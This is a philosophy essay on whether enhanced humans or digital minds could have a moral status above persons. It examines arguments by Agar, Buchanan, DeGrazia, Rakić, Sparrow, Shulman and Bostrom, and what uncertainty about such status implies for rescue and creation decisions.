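This seems too strict, because the ecologist also infers types she has never seen. But she has 50 species, and can use the number of rare ones to estimate how many she has missed. On Agar's view, the billions of beings with moral standing that we know of fall into only two classes, both extremely common. If we applied her rule to them, we would estimate that no classes are missing. But that estimate would apply only to the population sampled, and post-persons, if they are possible, belong to a different one.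 As Bergmann's doubt about unrepresentative samples would suggest, we can't use the rule to learn anything about them.

The comparison with other planets is weaker than Agar thinks for a related reason. We would have found intelligent life on our own planet however rare it was elsewhere, so finding it here doesn't make it reasonable to search for it on other planets. Mihailov and Dragomir say that scientists rely on background knowledge of physics and biology. Scientists know something about how life evolves and how common planets like ours are. We have no comparable theory of which cognitive improvements would affect moral status, or why.

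The size of the universe also supports the scientists' argument, whereas the size of the range above us doesn't support Agar's in the same way. To use invented figures, if there were ten billion suitable planets and each had a one in a billion chance of producing intelligent life, we should expect about ten to have it, and the probability that none did would be about 1 in 22,000. This calculation assumes that each planet's chance is independent of the others, which would be a mistake if some law of nature prevented intelligent life from evolving anywhere but here. Agar reasonably thinks such a law unlikely.

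But Buchanan's threshold would be a law of this sort for moral status. If nothing beyond accountability raises a being's status, that holds for minds twice as powerful as ours and for minds a billion times as powerful, so a larger range doesn't give us more separate chances of finding an exception. Agar would need an independent reason to think there is no such law, because he and Buchanan disagree about whether it exists.

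### Two hypotheses with the same predictions

On the *ladder hypothesis*, moral status has a level for sentience, another for accountability, and further levels as mental powers increase. On the *stopping hypothesis*, the levels for sentience and accountability are the only ones. Both hypotheses predict that rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and persons have more.

Suppose someone starts with a probability of 0.3 for the ladder hypothesis and 0.7 for the stopping hypothesis. Both hypotheses include the known levels, so those levels have a probability of 1 under each. After taking them into account, the probability of the ladder hypothesis is (1 × 0.3) ÷ (1 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.7) = 0.3. Someone who started at 0.8 would stay at 0.8, so the known levels can't settle the disagreement between these two people.

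Agar could fairly complain that the example leaves out people who were unsure whether persons outrank animals. To include them, we can add a hypothesis on which all beings with moral standing have the same status, and give each of the three hypotheses a probability of one third. If we then become convinced that persons outrank sheep, the single-status hypothesis is ruled out and the other two rise to one half each. So the known levels can make a higher status more probable than it was, but they support the stopping hypothesis just as much.

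A more ambitious version of the argument would treat thresholds as scattered at random along the scale of mental powers. We have found two in the range we have observed, so suppose that is the average number for a range of that size. If the range above us is ten times as large, we should expect about 20 more, and there would almost certainly be at least one.

This is probably the best version of Agar's argument, but it makes the large assumption that thresholds are scattered at random. Even if the average number in the observed range is two, the chance of finding exactly two there is only about 0.27, whereas under the stopping hypothesis it is 1. This result favours the stopping hypothesis only a little, since its supporters chose it to fit what we already believe. We might give it a lower prior for that reason, but then the conclusion again depends on the priors.

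Explaining why sentience and accountability matter could be more useful than counting levels, because we might then be able to work out whether to expect anything else to matter in the same way. Mihailov and Dragomir conclude that induction can't replace the account of a higher status that Buchanan asked for. They are right that the argument needs more theory, but the theory might not have to describe the higher capacity. With a good enough explanation of the levels we know, we could predict another level before we knew what it depended on.

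### Three routes to superhuman standing

In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel describes three ways a being might come to matter more than humans do. He does not extrapolate from the number of levels.

A being might have much more of something that already matters. A machine capable of vastly more pleasure than any human might count for more on a utilitarian view, as might a being with far greater rational capacities on a view that bases moral standing on reason. Others think humans matter because they can flourish in friendship, work and creative play, and a future being might be far better at all of these.

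Schwitzgebel recognises that if there is a threshold like Buchanan's, these beings would only be our equals. But he thinks a being might have so much more that the difference became one of kind, or its interests might deserve greater weight in practice even if its formal status was the same as ours. Utilitarians already reason in the second way when they prioritise humans over mice because human experience is richer.

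There might also be further levels of moral status if persons become hard to count. Future AI persons, if there ever are any, might divide, merge or overlap. Schwitzgebel imagines a being that can split into a hundred copies and later merge again, at least partly. We might have to treat it as one person for some purposes and give it more consideration for others, and there may be no definite answer to how many people it is. He says such a being could have a type of partly superhuman standing.

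Someone who doubts that post-persons are possible could accept this last case. We know exactly what the being can do, and we can see why its claims might outweigh a single human's. But this seems to be because it is, or could become, many persons, and ten ordinary people can already have a stronger claim than one. So the case doesn't show that any individual could count for more than a person.

The remaining route, and the most important one here, is the inconceivable property Z. Z would give its possessors a higher moral status than ours, just as the capacity to follow ethical norms gives us a higher status than sea turtles.

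The comparison gives a real example of a capacity that matters morally and that beings without it can't understand. But turtles also have capacities that we lack. They cross oceans partly by sensing the earth's magnetic field, and this doesn't give them a higher moral status than ours, just as echolocation doesn't give bats one. Most differences between the mental powers of animals seem to have no effect on moral status. So even if we were sure that future minds would have capacities we couldn't conceive of, the comparison wouldn't show that any of them was likely to be a Z.

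### Could the list be complete?

Schwitzgebel accepts that a monist, who thinks that only one thing gives a being moral standing, can simply deny that Z matters.

Most people in this debate can't use that answer. If only sentience mattered, persons would have no distinctive capacity that raised them above sheep, and if only practical reason mattered, sheep would have no moral standing. Supporters of the Respect Model accept both grounds, so they are pluralists, and they need some reason to think that humans have every feature that matters.

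A monist could try to avoid this choice by saying that sentience and practical reason are lower and higher degrees of one thing, such as having a point of view. But if persons outrank sheep because they have more of it, we have to ask again why beings with even more wouldn't outrank persons. The monist would need a strong threshold to stop the series, and appealing to a single ground doesn't provide one.

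The pluralist's best defence would be a principle that explains why the list has these items and no others. The proof that there are only five regular solids does this for geometry. Anyone who follows it knows there is no sixth, and doesn't have to worry that one might be too strange for humans to imagine.

A pluralist might propose that there are only two basic ways to wrong a being. We can make its life go worse for it, which requires that it can feel, or we can treat it as though it had no say, which requires that it can give reasons and respond to ours. If every wrong takes one or both of these forms, a being we can wrong in both ways has every ground of moral standing. A cleverer being might suffer more or have better reasons, but we could not wrong it in any further way.

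This gives the pluralist a reason to think the list is complete, but it falls well short of a proof. The geometer starts from a precise definition of a regular solid, but we have no equally clear definition of wronging someone. The pluralist may be dividing wrongs into two types only because those are the types that humans can suffer. The principle could rule out Z only if it came from an understanding of what wrongs are rather than from a survey of familiar examples.

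On the other hand, a feature missing from the pluralists' list might be one that sheep already have, whether or not humans share it. Discovering it might raise the status of animals, or give moral standing to something we now ignore, without putting anyone above persons. Schwitzgebel's challenge gives pluralists a reason to be less sure of their list, but no reason to expect a particular kind of mistake in it.

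### Theories nobody had thought of

Kyle Stanford also argues from past experience that there are things nobody has conceived of, but he has much more experience to draw on. Scientists often accept a theory because it does better than every rival they can think of. Stanford argues that they have repeatedly failed to think of serious rivals that fitted the available evidence about as well.

One of Stanford's examples is Charles Darwin's theory of inheritance. Darwin thought that the parts of the body gave off tiny particles, which gathered in the reproductive organs and passed on the parent's characteristics. On Stanford's reading, Darwin never considered that parents and offspring might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material. Later biologists did consider it. Stanford concludes from many such cases that scientists today have probably also missed serious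 alternatives to their theories.

Stanford's induction is better than Agar's in one important way, because it rests on many known cases of what he predicts. Someone eventually thought of the missing theories, so historians can check that earlier scientists had missed them. Agar has no example of a status above persons. Some philosophers reply to Stanford that modern science is larger and more sophisticated, so past failures are a poor guide to present ones. That reply would be less convincing about moral status, which far fewer people study.

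But an argument like Stanford's would support only the conclusion that our theory of moral status has serious rivals nobody has thought of. We still wouldn't know what those rivals implied. The best of them might add a level above persons or do away with levels altogether. And in all of Stanford's cases, human beings later thought of the missing theory. The cases therefore don't support Agar's view that the criteria for a higher status are permanently beyond us, and they give some encouragement to anyone who hopes to describe such a status.

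*A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* asks what it means for scientists to have failed to conceive of a *relevant* theory, and finds no simple answer that avoids weakening the induction. The same question is harder in ethics. We can call Darwin's omission a failure because later evidence supported the idea he missed. Philosophers still disagree about which moral theories are correct, so it is less clear which omissions count as failures.

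The history of ethics does contain some plausible examples of failures of imagination. Women had suffered sexual harassment long before the term was coined in the 1970s, but they had found it difficult to explain to others what was wrong. People had failed to conceive clearly of this type of wrong. Understanding it didn't involve any new capacity, though, and didn't raise anyone's moral status above that of persons.

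Jeremy Bentham's remarks about animals in 1789 are closer to the present question, because they concern what gives a being moral standing. He said the question was whether animals could suffer, not whether they could reason or talk. Most people already knew that animals could suffer, but many had missed how much it mattered.

So people have failed before to see the moral importance of a capacity they could easily describe, and a believer in post-persons could say that we are making the same mistake about the dictionary reader. But Bentham was asking people to take more notice of beings they had ranked too low, and Smith's examples of moral progress also corrected this kind of mistake. If we extrapolate from these cases, we should expect to find that we are still underrating some beings that already exist.

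## Can anyone describe a capacity that would confer a higher status?

Several philosophers have tried to answer Buchanan with an example of a capacity that would raise a being above persons. We can judge their attempts by three tests:

1. Can we say what the capacity enables its owner to do?
2. Is it more than a larger amount of a capacity that persons already have?
3. Does it explain why we must treat its owner differently from a person, in a way that makes the owner count for more?

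Accountability is an example of a good explanation for treating beings differently. As Buchanan (2012) points out in *Still unconvinced, but still tentative*, if a being can respond to reasons, we must reason with it instead of manipulating it. We may coerce it only under special conditions, and we may hold it responsible for what it does. None of this would make sense for a sheep. Buchanan has difficulty seeing how having more of this capacity, however much more, could have comparably important consequences.

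Someone who believes in weak thresholds will object to the demand for something new, but she still has to explain why a very large increase would matter when smaller ones don't.

### The post-persons of 2145

DeGrazia imagines that by 2145 planned genetic modification has produced a separate human population. Its members typically learn ten to twelve languages, because they never lose a small child's ability to absorb them. Their ordinary memories would seem extraordinary to us, and they easily notice how their genes and upbringing incline them to think in certain ways. They are impartial whenever morality requires it, and they judge as well in a crisis as at leisure. Weakness of will is so rare among them that they regard it as a sign of a psychological disorder.

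These people disagree about how much we count. Some think that only they are nearly inviolable, and that they may sacrifice us whenever this would have the best results overall. Of these, some rank us above animals and others put us on the same level. Some of their opponents hold that being a person is enough for full status, and others that all sentient beings have the same status.

DeGrazia isn't sure who is right. He defends only a comparative claim, that post-persons would have about as much reason to rank themselves above persons as persons have to rank themselves above animals. Someone could accept this and reject both rankings. DeGrazia is inclined to do so, since he tentatively prefers the view that all sentient beings have the same status. His claim is a problem mainly for supporters of the Respect Model, who already rank persons above animals.

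We can easily understand what DeGrazia's post-persons can do, but everything on his list is a better version of something people do now, and even Agar concedes that such improvements seem to produce only superior persons. DeGrazia's story also leaves open whether they would raise anyone's status. The people of 2145 know exactly what they can do and reason better than we do, but they still disagree about whether it gives them a higher status. Their disagreement is fictional but easy to believe, and it suggests that deferring to superior minds, as Agar recommends, might not give us a single answer.

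### The slightly accountable dog

Buchanan replies that these beings would be more morally admirable than we are but would not have a higher status. This fits how we treat each other now. We might admire an honest woman much more than her neighbour, who lies and cheats, but a surgeon may not kill the neighbour and use his organs to save her.

Buchanan had also suggested to DeGrazia that accountability makes all the difference, since persons and post-persons both have it and dogs don't. DeGrazia's answer goes roughly like this, though he doesn't number the steps:

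1. A well-trained dog is slightly accountable, because we can expect it to come when called and not to bite friends of the family. A young child whom we expect not to hit other children is slightly accountable too.
2. So on the Respect Model, dogs have a lower status because they are much less accountable than persons, and not because they aren't accountable at all.
3. Persons are much less accountable than post-persons, who judge moral questions far more reliably.
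4. So the Respect Model should also give persons a lower status than post-persons.

Buchanan denies that even the most intelligent dogs are accountable for reasons at all. A dog that has learned not to bite has responded to its training, but it can't ask why biting is wrong or protest that a guest provoked it. The child is a better example for DeGrazia, since a three-year-old can sometimes say why she hit her brother. But a child who can do that has begun to give reasons, so Buchanan can treat her as a borderline case of the capacity he has in mind.

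DeGrazia also moves too quickly from reliability to accountability. A man who keeps breaking his promises is unreliable, but we hold him to account for every promise he breaks. We would stop only if we thought he couldn't help it. DeGrazia could reply that post-persons would think we can't help our failures, because we have biases we can't detect. People do partly excuse a mistake that someone had no way of noticing. But post-persons could point out our biases to us. If we can understand the criticism and try to do better, we are accountable in Buchanan's sense.

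Suppose, though, that dogs, persons and post-persons do all belong on one scale of accountability. The comparison then depends on how we measure the distances between them. Let a dog score an invented 2 out of 100, a person 50 and a post-person 98. The two differences look equal, at 48 points each. But the person has 25 times as much accountability as the dog, while the post-person has less than twice as much as the person. DeGrazia would need to say why we should subtract the scores instead of dividing them, or why post-persons would be further ahead of us than this.

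### Where is the second threshold?

Buchanan thinks DeGrazia must either give up thresholds or admit that he can't say where the second one is. Without thresholds, whichever of two accountable beings had the greater capacity would have the higher status. There would then be indefinitely many levels of moral status, and existing people would no longer be equal. Buchanan also thinks we can judge more confidently whether a being responds to reasons at all than whether it does so well enough to have a higher status.

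DeGrazia wants to keep a threshold, since he says persons would be equal to each other but rank below post-persons. He could answer, as Buchanan does about personhood, that a threshold can be fuzzy and still leave clear cases. The people of 2145 would be clearly above the second threshold and everyone alive now clearly below it.

This is a fair answer about location, but a more serious problem remains. At Buchanan's threshold, a being becomes able to answer for what it does, and we acquire new duties towards it. DeGrazia hasn't described a comparable change between our level of reliability and that of the people of 2145.

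Wilson (2012) defends equality in *Persons, post-persons and thresholds*. He argues that DeGrazia's comparison presupposes that the moral equality assumption is false, and that DeGrazia has given no reason to disbelieve it. He adds that even if DeGrazia were right about moral status, his conclusions about weighing human against animal interests might not follow.

The first charge is a little too strong if the assumption covers every possible person. DeGrazia does offer a reason to reject that version, namely that the Respect Model's case for ranking us above animals works equally well for ranking post-persons above us. Whether this is a good reason depends largely on how animals such as dogs differ from us. If accountability is what matters and dogs have none, the two rankings don't rest on the same kind of difference, and Wilson is right that equality holds.

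In *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status* (2012), DeGrazia concedes that Buchanan makes a decent case about dogs. He doubts that there is a meaningful break between the most immature persons and the most cognitively complex animals, but he sets this doubt aside. He objects to Buchanan's claim that accountability is the only property that gives full and equal status, calling it "somewhat arbitrary". Other philosophers have proposed awareness of oneself over time, agency, symbolic thought, or moral agency in a broader sense as the basis for this status. DeGrazia finds these no less plausible and says there is ample evidence that they come in different forms and degrees.

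This reply lets DeGrazia rebuild the comparison without relying on the dog's accountability. If what matters is awareness of oneself over time, some animals may have a little, we have more, and the people of 2145 would have more still. But Buchanan has a reason for singling out accountability, because he can say what we owe to a being that has it. It is harder to name a duty that we owe to someone just because she can think in symbols. And if several properties matter, each in degrees, it is harder to explain the equality of existing persons, which DeGrazia also wants to preserve.

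### Always doing what one believes is right

The people of 2145 almost never give in to weakness of will. For Rakić, a being that *never* did so would be a post-person, so the second threshold lies at complete freedom from weakness of will. He also thinks this solves Agar's problem about describing post-persons. We don't need a superior intellect to understand what it would be like to always act on our moral beliefs, because we lack only the motivation to do it.

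Rakić uses himself as an example of an ordinary person. "Mere Vojin" is tired and takes the only free seat on a bus just ahead of a woman in her ninth month of pregnancy, knowing that this is wrong. Rakić says that people who are unwilling to do what they know is right are, on those occasions, incapable of moral action. He concludes that a being that always acted on its moral beliefs would differ from us in kind.

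But being unwilling to do something isn't the same as being unable to do it. If the man on the bus could have stayed on his feet, he had the capacity to act rightly and didn't use it. A post-person would then have the same capacity and use it more consistently. If the man couldn't have stood any longer because he was about to faint, we wouldn't blame him, and the example would no longer show a moral failing.

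Acting on one's moral beliefs is also only as good as the beliefs. An inquisitor who believes he has a duty to burn heretics, and always acts on that belief, has closed the gap Rakić describes. Rakić says that moral enhancement would improve our understanding of morality as well as our motivation, so he could exclude the inquisitor. But moral understanding comes in degrees, so the boundary would be less sharp than the word "always" makes it seem.

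We would treat Rakić's post-persons differently in some ways. We could lend them money without a contract, or put them in charge of a prison without inspecting it. But we already trust our most reliable friends in this way, and we don't think sacrificing one of them would have to save more lives to be justified than sacrificing anyone else would.

Rakić also says he doesn't know what other enhancement could take us beyond our present status. He uses this failure to imagine alternatives as support for his candidate, but it would support his view only if we already knew that some enhancement would raise our status.

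### New capacities and new interests

Buchanan and DeGrazia argue mostly about capacities for reasoning and moral judgement, but Sparrow thinks post-persons are easier to conceive of if moral status depends on interests. In *The perils of post persons* he recalls that some utilitarian philosophers distinguish persons from many animals because persons can want to go on existing, so killing them frustrates a desire those animals don't have. On this account, a new capacity makes a moral difference by creating a new interest. Sparrow suggests this could happen again if post-persons were telepathic, lived for hundreds of centuries, or experienced pleasures we can't imagine.

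He doesn't say which new interests these capacities would create, and a very long life seems to create none. Someone who dies at 30 instead of at 80 loses 50 years. A being that dies at 30 instead of at 20,000 loses 19,970 years, about 400 times as many. That may be an excellent reason to rescue the long-lived being first. But people of 20 usually have many more years to lose than people of 80, and this doesn't give them a higher moral status.

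The unimaginable pleasures are an intermediate case. We don't know what they would feel like, but we know they are pleasures, so we understand why it would be bad to deprive someone of them. As with a long life, though, we understand only that their owner would have more to lose, not why the owner would have a higher status.

Sparrow's other suggestion, that higher beings might redraw the category of persons, doesn't require a second threshold. Human needs and abilities partly determine what we accept as a reason, or as a satisfactory answer to a complaint. Buchanan had considered that enhanced people might cooperate in ways that excluded the rest of us, and might therefore have additional civil and political rights. Sparrow adds that they might also hold each other accountable in these new ways, and judge that we can't do so well enough to count as persons. He says we already deny personhood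 to children who have some ability to reason. Creatures that lived for 100,000 years might see us as gadflies, unable to sustain a thought long enough to reason effectively.

This would avoid Buchanan's dilemma, because the existing threshold would move above us, but the creatures could be wrong about us. An 80-year human life is to 100,000 years roughly what 23 days are to 80 years. If we met people who lived for only 23 days, and one of them made a promise on Monday, kept it on Thursday and explained why it had mattered, we would have no grounds for saying that she couldn't reason or answer for what she did.

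The comparison with children doesn't clearly help Sparrow either. We excuse young children from many responsibilities and don't let them vote or sign contracts, but most people think it is at least as wrong to sacrifice a child as an adult. Post-persons might exclude us from their courts and parliaments for similar reasons, but that wouldn't entitle them to treat us as we treat sheep.

### Minds that benefit more

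*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) distinguishes two ways a mind that runs on a computer might have stronger claims than ours. A *super-beneficiary* is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. A *super-patient* has a superhuman moral status, so its interests count for more than a human's even when they are no stronger.

To see the difference between a super-beneficiary and a super-patient, suppose that the strength of a claim is the strength of an interest multiplied by its owner's status. The philosopher Shelly Kagan similarly holds that we should weight interests by status. A human with an interest of 10 in some resource and a status of 1 has a claim of 10. A super-beneficiary with an interest of 30 and a status of 1 has a claim of 30, and so does a super-patient with an interest of 10 and a status of 3. If all three have equally bad headaches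 and there is only one painkiller, the super-patient has the best claim to it, while the super-beneficiary and the human have equal claims.

Shulman and Bostrom mainly discuss super-beneficiaries, because they recognise super-patients are controversial. They think a digital mind on fast hardware might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, and might also enjoy much more intense pleasures. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few moments in a fire, but no single meal can improve those chances nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. An engineered mind need not have this imbalance, and might have pleasures as good as the worst torture is bad. This is a better description than Sparrow's, because it places the unfamiliar pleasures on a scale we partly know.

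Such a mind could have an enormous amount at stake, but it wouldn't have a better claim to the painkiller. On some theories of well-being, a mind could even be a super-beneficiary by having preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. It would be strange if this gave the mind a higher status than persons have.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* also objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to confuse one individual outweighing us with a large group outweighing us. One way they suggest digital minds could have stronger claims than ours is by reproducing very quickly. A billion digital minds might together have a stronger claim than a million humans, but this wouldn't show that any one of them counted for more than a human.

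Shulman and Bostrom report an argument about super-patients, from Kagan and others, that the capacities behind human status could exist to a superhuman degree. Anyone who accepts Buchanan's threshold will grant this but deny that it affects status.

| Candidate | Can we describe it? | Is it new in kind? | Would its owner count for more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeGrazia's reliable moral agents | Yes | No | Not shown, though they are more admirable |
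| Rakić's beings who always act on their moral beliefs | Yes | Doubtful | Not shown, though we could trust them more |
| Sparrow's lives of hundreds of centuries | Yes | No | Only because they have more to lose |
| Sparrow's unimaginable pleasures | Partly | Unclear | Only because they have more to lose |
| Sparrow's telepathy | Yes | Possibly | Unclear |
| Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries | Mostly | Mostly not | Only because they have more at stake |

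### A dilemma about description

These candidates suggest a dilemma for anyone who believes in post-persons. A capacity we can describe tends to look like more of what persons already have. But if we leave the capacity undescribed, as Schwitzgebel does with his property Z, the claim that it would confer a higher status has very little content.

We can describe some capacities that are new in kind, rather than more of what we have. Rakić mentions the ability to visualise dimensions unknown to us. A being that could see in four spatial dimensions would see the inside of a locked safe without opening it, much as we see the inside of a square drawn on paper. But this ability gives us no reason to think that the being would count for more. The believer's difficulty is to find a capacity that is new and also has the right kind of moral importance.

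Telepathy comes closest, if telepaths could share experiences directly, so that one would feel another's grief as the other feels it. Ordinary people can't do this. Exchanging silent messages would be less novel, since it would be like having a built-in telephone. Sharing experiences would also make new kinds of mistreatment possible. Someone could cut a telepath off from the minds around her, or hurt her with a hateful thought that nobody else would notice. We might then have a duty to telepaths, which we don't have to each other, to restrain what we think.

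We can make almost any new wrong look familiar by describing it generally enough. For example, we could say that manipulating a person is just another way of frustrating a creature, which can also happen to a sheep, and then practical reason wouldn't seem new either. So it seems too easy for a doubter to say that these wrongs are familiar because cutting a telepath off is like solitary confinement and the hateful thought is like an insult.

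A better reply is that a new protection isn't necessarily a higher status. DeGrazia drags his dog to the vet and stops his young daughter from drinking alcohol, in both cases for their own good. Treating a competent adult this way would need a serious justification, because she is entitled to make such decisions herself. But this doesn't show that adults have a higher moral status than children. Similarly, we might have to guard our thoughts around a telepath even if she had no better claim than we do to the only available painkiller.

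Telepathy is a plausible example of a capacity that we can describe, that isn't just a stronger version of one we already have, and that affects how we should treat anyone who has it. But it doesn't give them a higher moral status, or at least nobody has explained why it would.

The Respect Model has a similar gap. We must reason with persons and not with sheep, but this doesn't by itself explain why one person should count for more than five sheep. A Kantian will say that we may not sacrifice a being who can answer for herself. This claim goes well beyond a duty to reason with her and needs its own defence. If nobody can provide one, doubters are holding the case for post-persons to a standard that the case for persons doesn't meet. This wouldn't help believers much, though, because the case for post-persons usually assumes that persons outrank animals.

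A theory can also have substantial content even if it leaves something undescribed. In 1866, Gregor Mendel explained inheritance in peas by "factors" whose physical nature he didn't know, but he could say what they did. In modern terms, each plant has two copies of a factor and passes one on at random, and a dominant copy hides a recessive one. If both parents have one copy of each type, the chance that a seedling gets two recessive copies is ½ × ½ = ¼, so about three quarters of the offspring should show the dominant trait, which Mendel could check by counting his plants.

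A believer in post-persons could try to describe a capacity by its role in the same way. She might say that it is related to accountability as accountability is related to sentience, so that its owner could suffer a wrong that no person could suffer, and would therefore count for more. This description has some content, since it rules out long lives and fast thinking and explains why telepathy isn't enough. But it gives us nothing to count or observe, so we couldn't use it to check whether someone who claimed to have the capacity was right.

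## What follows for the treatment of possible minds?

A stranger arrives at a hospital and says she should get the last bed because she has a capacity that puts her above persons. If the capacity is telepathy, the staff can test her. They take her sister to another room, show the sister ten cards, each with one of five symbols picked at random, and ask the stranger to name them. Someone guessing would get all ten right about once in ten million attempts (5¹⁰ is 9,765,625). The test would give the staff good evidence about whether she was telepathic, though they would still have to decide whether telepathy gave her a better claim to the bed.

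If someone can say only that she has a morally important capacity that nobody else could understand, other people can't test whether she has it or whether anyone else lacks it. This is a difficulty for the idea of a capacity that is both undescribed and unrealised, because we would have to know what to look for before we could say that no existing being has it.

### Whom should we rescue?

Perhaps the staff don't need to be sure. In the opening chapter of *Rethinking Moral Status*, Clarke and Savulescu argue that a mere chance of higher status can sometimes settle what we should do. In their example, a human and a cognitively superior post-human are both about to die, and we can rescue only one. We don't know whether the post-human has a higher status than the human or the same status. Rescuing the human might be wrong, but rescuing the post-human can't be, because if they have the same status,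 we may choose either. Clarke and Savulescu therefore think we ought to rescue the post-human.

This works only if the post-human's status is at least as high as the human's. But Clarke and Savulescu also say that new kinds of beings, including post-humans, artificial intelligences and uploaded minds, might have a status lower or higher than ours. In the rescue case, the post-human's superior mind makes a lower status unlikely. We have no similar reason to think a lower status unlikely for a being whose only claim to a higher one is that it might have some undescribed capacity.

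If either choice could be wrong, we have to weigh the chances. Suppose a person counts for 1, a being with the undescribed capacity for 2, and a being that falls short of personhood for 0.5. These figures are invented. The table shows the average weight of a newcomer with a 1% chance of having the capacity.

| Chance of higher status | Chance of lower status | Newcomer's average weight | Whom to favour |
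|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 1.01 | The newcomer |
| 1% | 2% | 1.00 | Neither |
| 1% | 4% | 0.99 | The ordinary person |

The chance of higher status is the same in every row, but the answer changes.

We might also have to choose between two newcomers, one that sees ultraviolet light and one that never sleeps. If both are at least persons, we should favour the first only if it is more likely to have the capacity. We don't know what the capacity is, so we can't say whether seeing ultraviolet makes having it more likely than never sleeping does. The possibility of a higher status therefore gives us no reason to prefer either.

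Giving the capacity more moral weight doesn't break the tie if ordinary people are just as likely to have it. Suppose it made its owner count for ten million persons. A newcomer with a one-in-a-million chance of having it would then have an average weight of about 11, and if we counted each ordinary person as one, we might have to let ten of them die to save it. But we can't rule out that one of the ten has the capacity, or that a bat has it. If each of the ten also has a one-in-a-million chance, their combined weight is about 110, and we should save them instead.

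Clarke and Savulescu mention another policy, treating newcomers as our equals until we have compelling evidence that they rank higher. They reject it for their rescue case, but it seems reasonable for beings who are clearly persons and might have an undescribed capacity. We would need to revise the policy if we found a sign that the capacity was present, even if we still couldn't say what it was. Agar thinks greater cognitive powers would be such a sign, because he expects them to accompany higher status.

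### Should we avoid creating post-persons?

Agar concludes that we shouldn't enhance anyone's cognitive powers so far that we risk creating a post-person. Even if post-persons never abused their power and treated us exactly as we deserved, he thinks we would lose a great deal, because their needs would rightly take precedence over ours. In his view, we have no obligation to create them, and if we don't, nobody will have to meet their needs. He isn't certain that post-persons are possible or that their arrival would be bad for us, but he compares the risk with climate change, where a moderate probability of disaster is enough to justify cutting emissions.

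He expects most of our losses to come from what he calls *supreme opportunities*, in which someone could gain a large benefit only by sacrificing another being. These are much more common than emergencies in which a sacrifice would prevent a catastrophe. Researchers perform painful and lethal experiments on monkeys to find treatments for people, but they are not allowed to do this to a person, however useful the results. Post-persons might likewise be entitled to experiment on us. If they had developed from human beings, our bodies would also be good models of their diseases.

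Whether post-persons would be entitled to sacrifice persons for such benefits depends on why we may not do so now. One explanation is that persons are capable of practical reason, and we would keep that capacity if post-persons existed. Another is that persons have the highest moral status of anyone involved, which would no longer be true. Agar prefers the second because we think it acceptable to feed carrots to rabbits and to experiment on monkeys for the sake of people. But carrots and monkeys lack both practical reason and the highest status, so these examples fit either explanation. To choose between them, we would need a being that could reason practically but had a lower status than another, and Agar and Buchanan disagree about whether such a being is possible.

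Agar also doubts that post-persons would make up for our losses. Monkeys suffer in research on Parkinson's disease, but we would object if a doctor put a monkey ahead of a human patient on the waiting list for the resulting treatment. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, replies that in making this comparison Agar overlooks his own assumption that post-persons would never mistreat us, whereas people often mistreat animals. We should therefore ask how animals would fare if people treated them only in morally justified ways, and it isn't obvious that they would be worse off than in a world without people. The answer depends on how much compensation morality requires, which Agar doesn't discuss. Buchanan adds that beings as morally improved as DeGrazia's post-persons might solve many of our problems.

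It might be right to create post-persons even if they made life worse for us. Persson (2013), in *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?*, accepts that they are possible but thinks Agar's argument is biased in favour of ordinary persons. Creating post-persons would be bad overall only if their benefits didn't outweigh our losses, and Persson says Agar hasn't shown this.

According to Clarke and Savulescu, Agar answers Persson that he is not merely taking our side. His view of justice, based on John Rawls's, gives priority to the worst off, who would probably be us in a world with post-persons. Suppose, using invented figures, that ordinary lives have a value of 60 without post-persons and 50 with them, while post-persons' lives have a value of 200. Agar can reject this change because the worst off fall from 60 to 50, however well the post-persons live. But if post-persons' discoveries raised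 the value of our lives to 70, the same view would count in favour of creating them. Agar's answer therefore depends on his claim that we would not receive enough compensation, which Douglas disputes.

Agar would also have to explain why the worst off are human beings and not animals. If his principle covered animals, it might have condemned the arrival of persons. Douglas imagines a God-like observer who must decide whether to add persons to a world that has all the sentient animals that exist now but no persons. Adding them would make life worse for the other animals, without compensation, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives. Douglas thinks it is not at all clear that the observer would be wrong to create them. If it would not be wrong, it might also be acceptable to create post-persons, whose lives might be even better than ours.

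This is a good objection to the view that uncompensated harm is always decisive. It is less persuasive to people who think a good life gives us no reason to create the person who would live it. Douglas offers them another argument, that if people became post-persons through enhancement and remained the same individuals, they would benefit by becoming harder to sacrifice.

The comparison with climate change has a further weakness. Climate scientists can explain how emissions warm the planet and estimate how much warming to expect. Agar's only basis for linking greater intelligence to higher moral status is his induction from the known levels of status. Without that induction, an undescribed capacity might appear in a slightly altered mind and be absent from a vastly intelligent one. Avoiding the risk would then mean creating no new kinds of minds, and even this would not help if some existing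 animal already had the capacity.

In *The perils of post persons*, Sparrow gives a reason for caution that doesn't depend on a theory of higher status. He thinks the most important question is whether post-persons *would* sacrifice us, not whether they would be justified. Humans treat animals appallingly, including primates with as good a claim to be persons as many humans. Powerful beings might treat us the same way even if we were their moral equals. Terrill suggests that concern for our own protection could be a reason to strengthen protections for beings with lower moral status. We could begin with animals now, without knowing what would make anyone a post-person, although post-persons might not follow our example.

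### Would equal status protect us?

DeGrazia prefers what he calls the *Interests Model*, on which all sentient beings have the same moral status. On this view, we still shouldn't treat them all alike. If four people and a dog are in a sinking lifeboat that can hold only four, we should throw the dog overboard, and DeGrazia can explain this by saying the dog would lose less by dying than any of the people would. The model also explains why cruelty to animals is wrong, and it doesn't give a lower status to humans who lack the capacities of persons.

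DeGrazia sees it as a further advantage of the Interests Model that post-persons would not rank above us. Douglas answers that we could owe another being more than we owe each other either because its interests matter more than ours, which is what higher status means, or because it has more interests or stronger ones. The model rules out only the first reason. Douglas would expect the people of 2145 in DeGrazia's story to have many more and much stronger interests than we do. We might then have to give up basic medical care so that they could have sophisticated treatments, or lose our political influence to them.

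The same holds for Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries. If one of them had three times our interest in a treatment, it would get the treatment instead of us, just as a being with three times our moral status would. Sparrow finds it mysterious that interest-based theories are supposed to comfort us.

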